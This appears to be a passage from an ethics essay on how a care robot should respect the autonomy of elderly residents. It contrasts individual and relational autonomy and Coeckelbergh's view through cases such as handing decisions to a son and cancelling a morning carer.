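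He has a point, because a system that lets each user choose can accommodate many ways of life but treats each as an individual's choice. It therefore isn't neutral between his outlook and a liberal one, even if it meets the standard of liberal neutrality by not ranking them. Asking Mrs Lin to choose may also change the family. She might have gone along happily with the usual discussion, but now she has to declare whether she trusts her son.

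The best defence of asking her is that the alternatives are harder for her to change. If the machine begins with her own choice and she wants her family to decide, she can say so in one sentence. But if it begins with the family's authority, she can decide for herself only with the permission of the people she wants to be free of. The machine can still ask tactfully. It could begin with "Who would you like to be here when we talk about your medicines?", include everyone she names in the conversation, and check with her alone later. It should ask Mrs Brandt the same question, since it can't tell from either woman's surname how her family makes decisions.

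### Handing decisions over

Mrs Lin can be acting autonomously if she answers that her son should decide. Wang and colleagues count choosing help from others as acting on one's own free will, and people often leave decisions to accountants and surgeons. As with agreeing to pressure in advance, she must have a real choice and be able to take decisions back from him.

Theorists of relational autonomy disagree about a woman who defers to her son because she grew up believing that women should obey. Some think her choice is autonomous if she endorses it on reflection, while others think such an upbringing undermines her autonomy. A machine cannot investigate how someone was raised, but it can detect whether she is afraid of her son and let her take back a decision just by saying so.

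Her son's authority also has limits. He can choose the time of the reminders, talk to the doctor and receive the log. But if she pushes the tablet away on Tuesday, she has taken back at least that decision, and his agreement does not count as her consent.

### Cancelling the carer and answering the bell

The three approaches recommend different behaviour when Mrs Brandt tells her machine, "Cancel the morning carer. You can help me wash from now on." Suppose the machine can help her wash safely.

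If individual autonomy comes first, the machine checks that the woman understands what she is giving up by cancelling her carer's visits, then cancels them. With relational autonomy, it first asks whether anyone has suggested this to her, perhaps a daughter who complains about the cost, and offers a conversation with the carer or a friend. If she still wants to cancel, it does so and asks again in a month. A machine designed on Coeckelbergh's principles would pass on her request so that somebody came to find out what was wrong with the visits, and would offer to help the carer with the washing. She could still send the carer away, but the machine wouldn't take over the visits.

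The relational response is the best of these as long as it stops at one conversation. Mrs Brandt may say that the carer arrives too early or has cold hands, which the care provider could put right. But if she simply prefers to wash without company, refusing her the machine would impose other people's idea of a good life on her.

The approaches agree on what the machine should do when a resident rings because she needs the toilet and can't get there alone. It should help her at once if it safely can, and otherwise fetch a human and tell her truthfully how long she will have to wait. She has made her decision and needs help to carry it out. If nobody comes, she learns that asking is pointless, and she may stop asking for other things as well. She also has a need that somebody should notice and meet.
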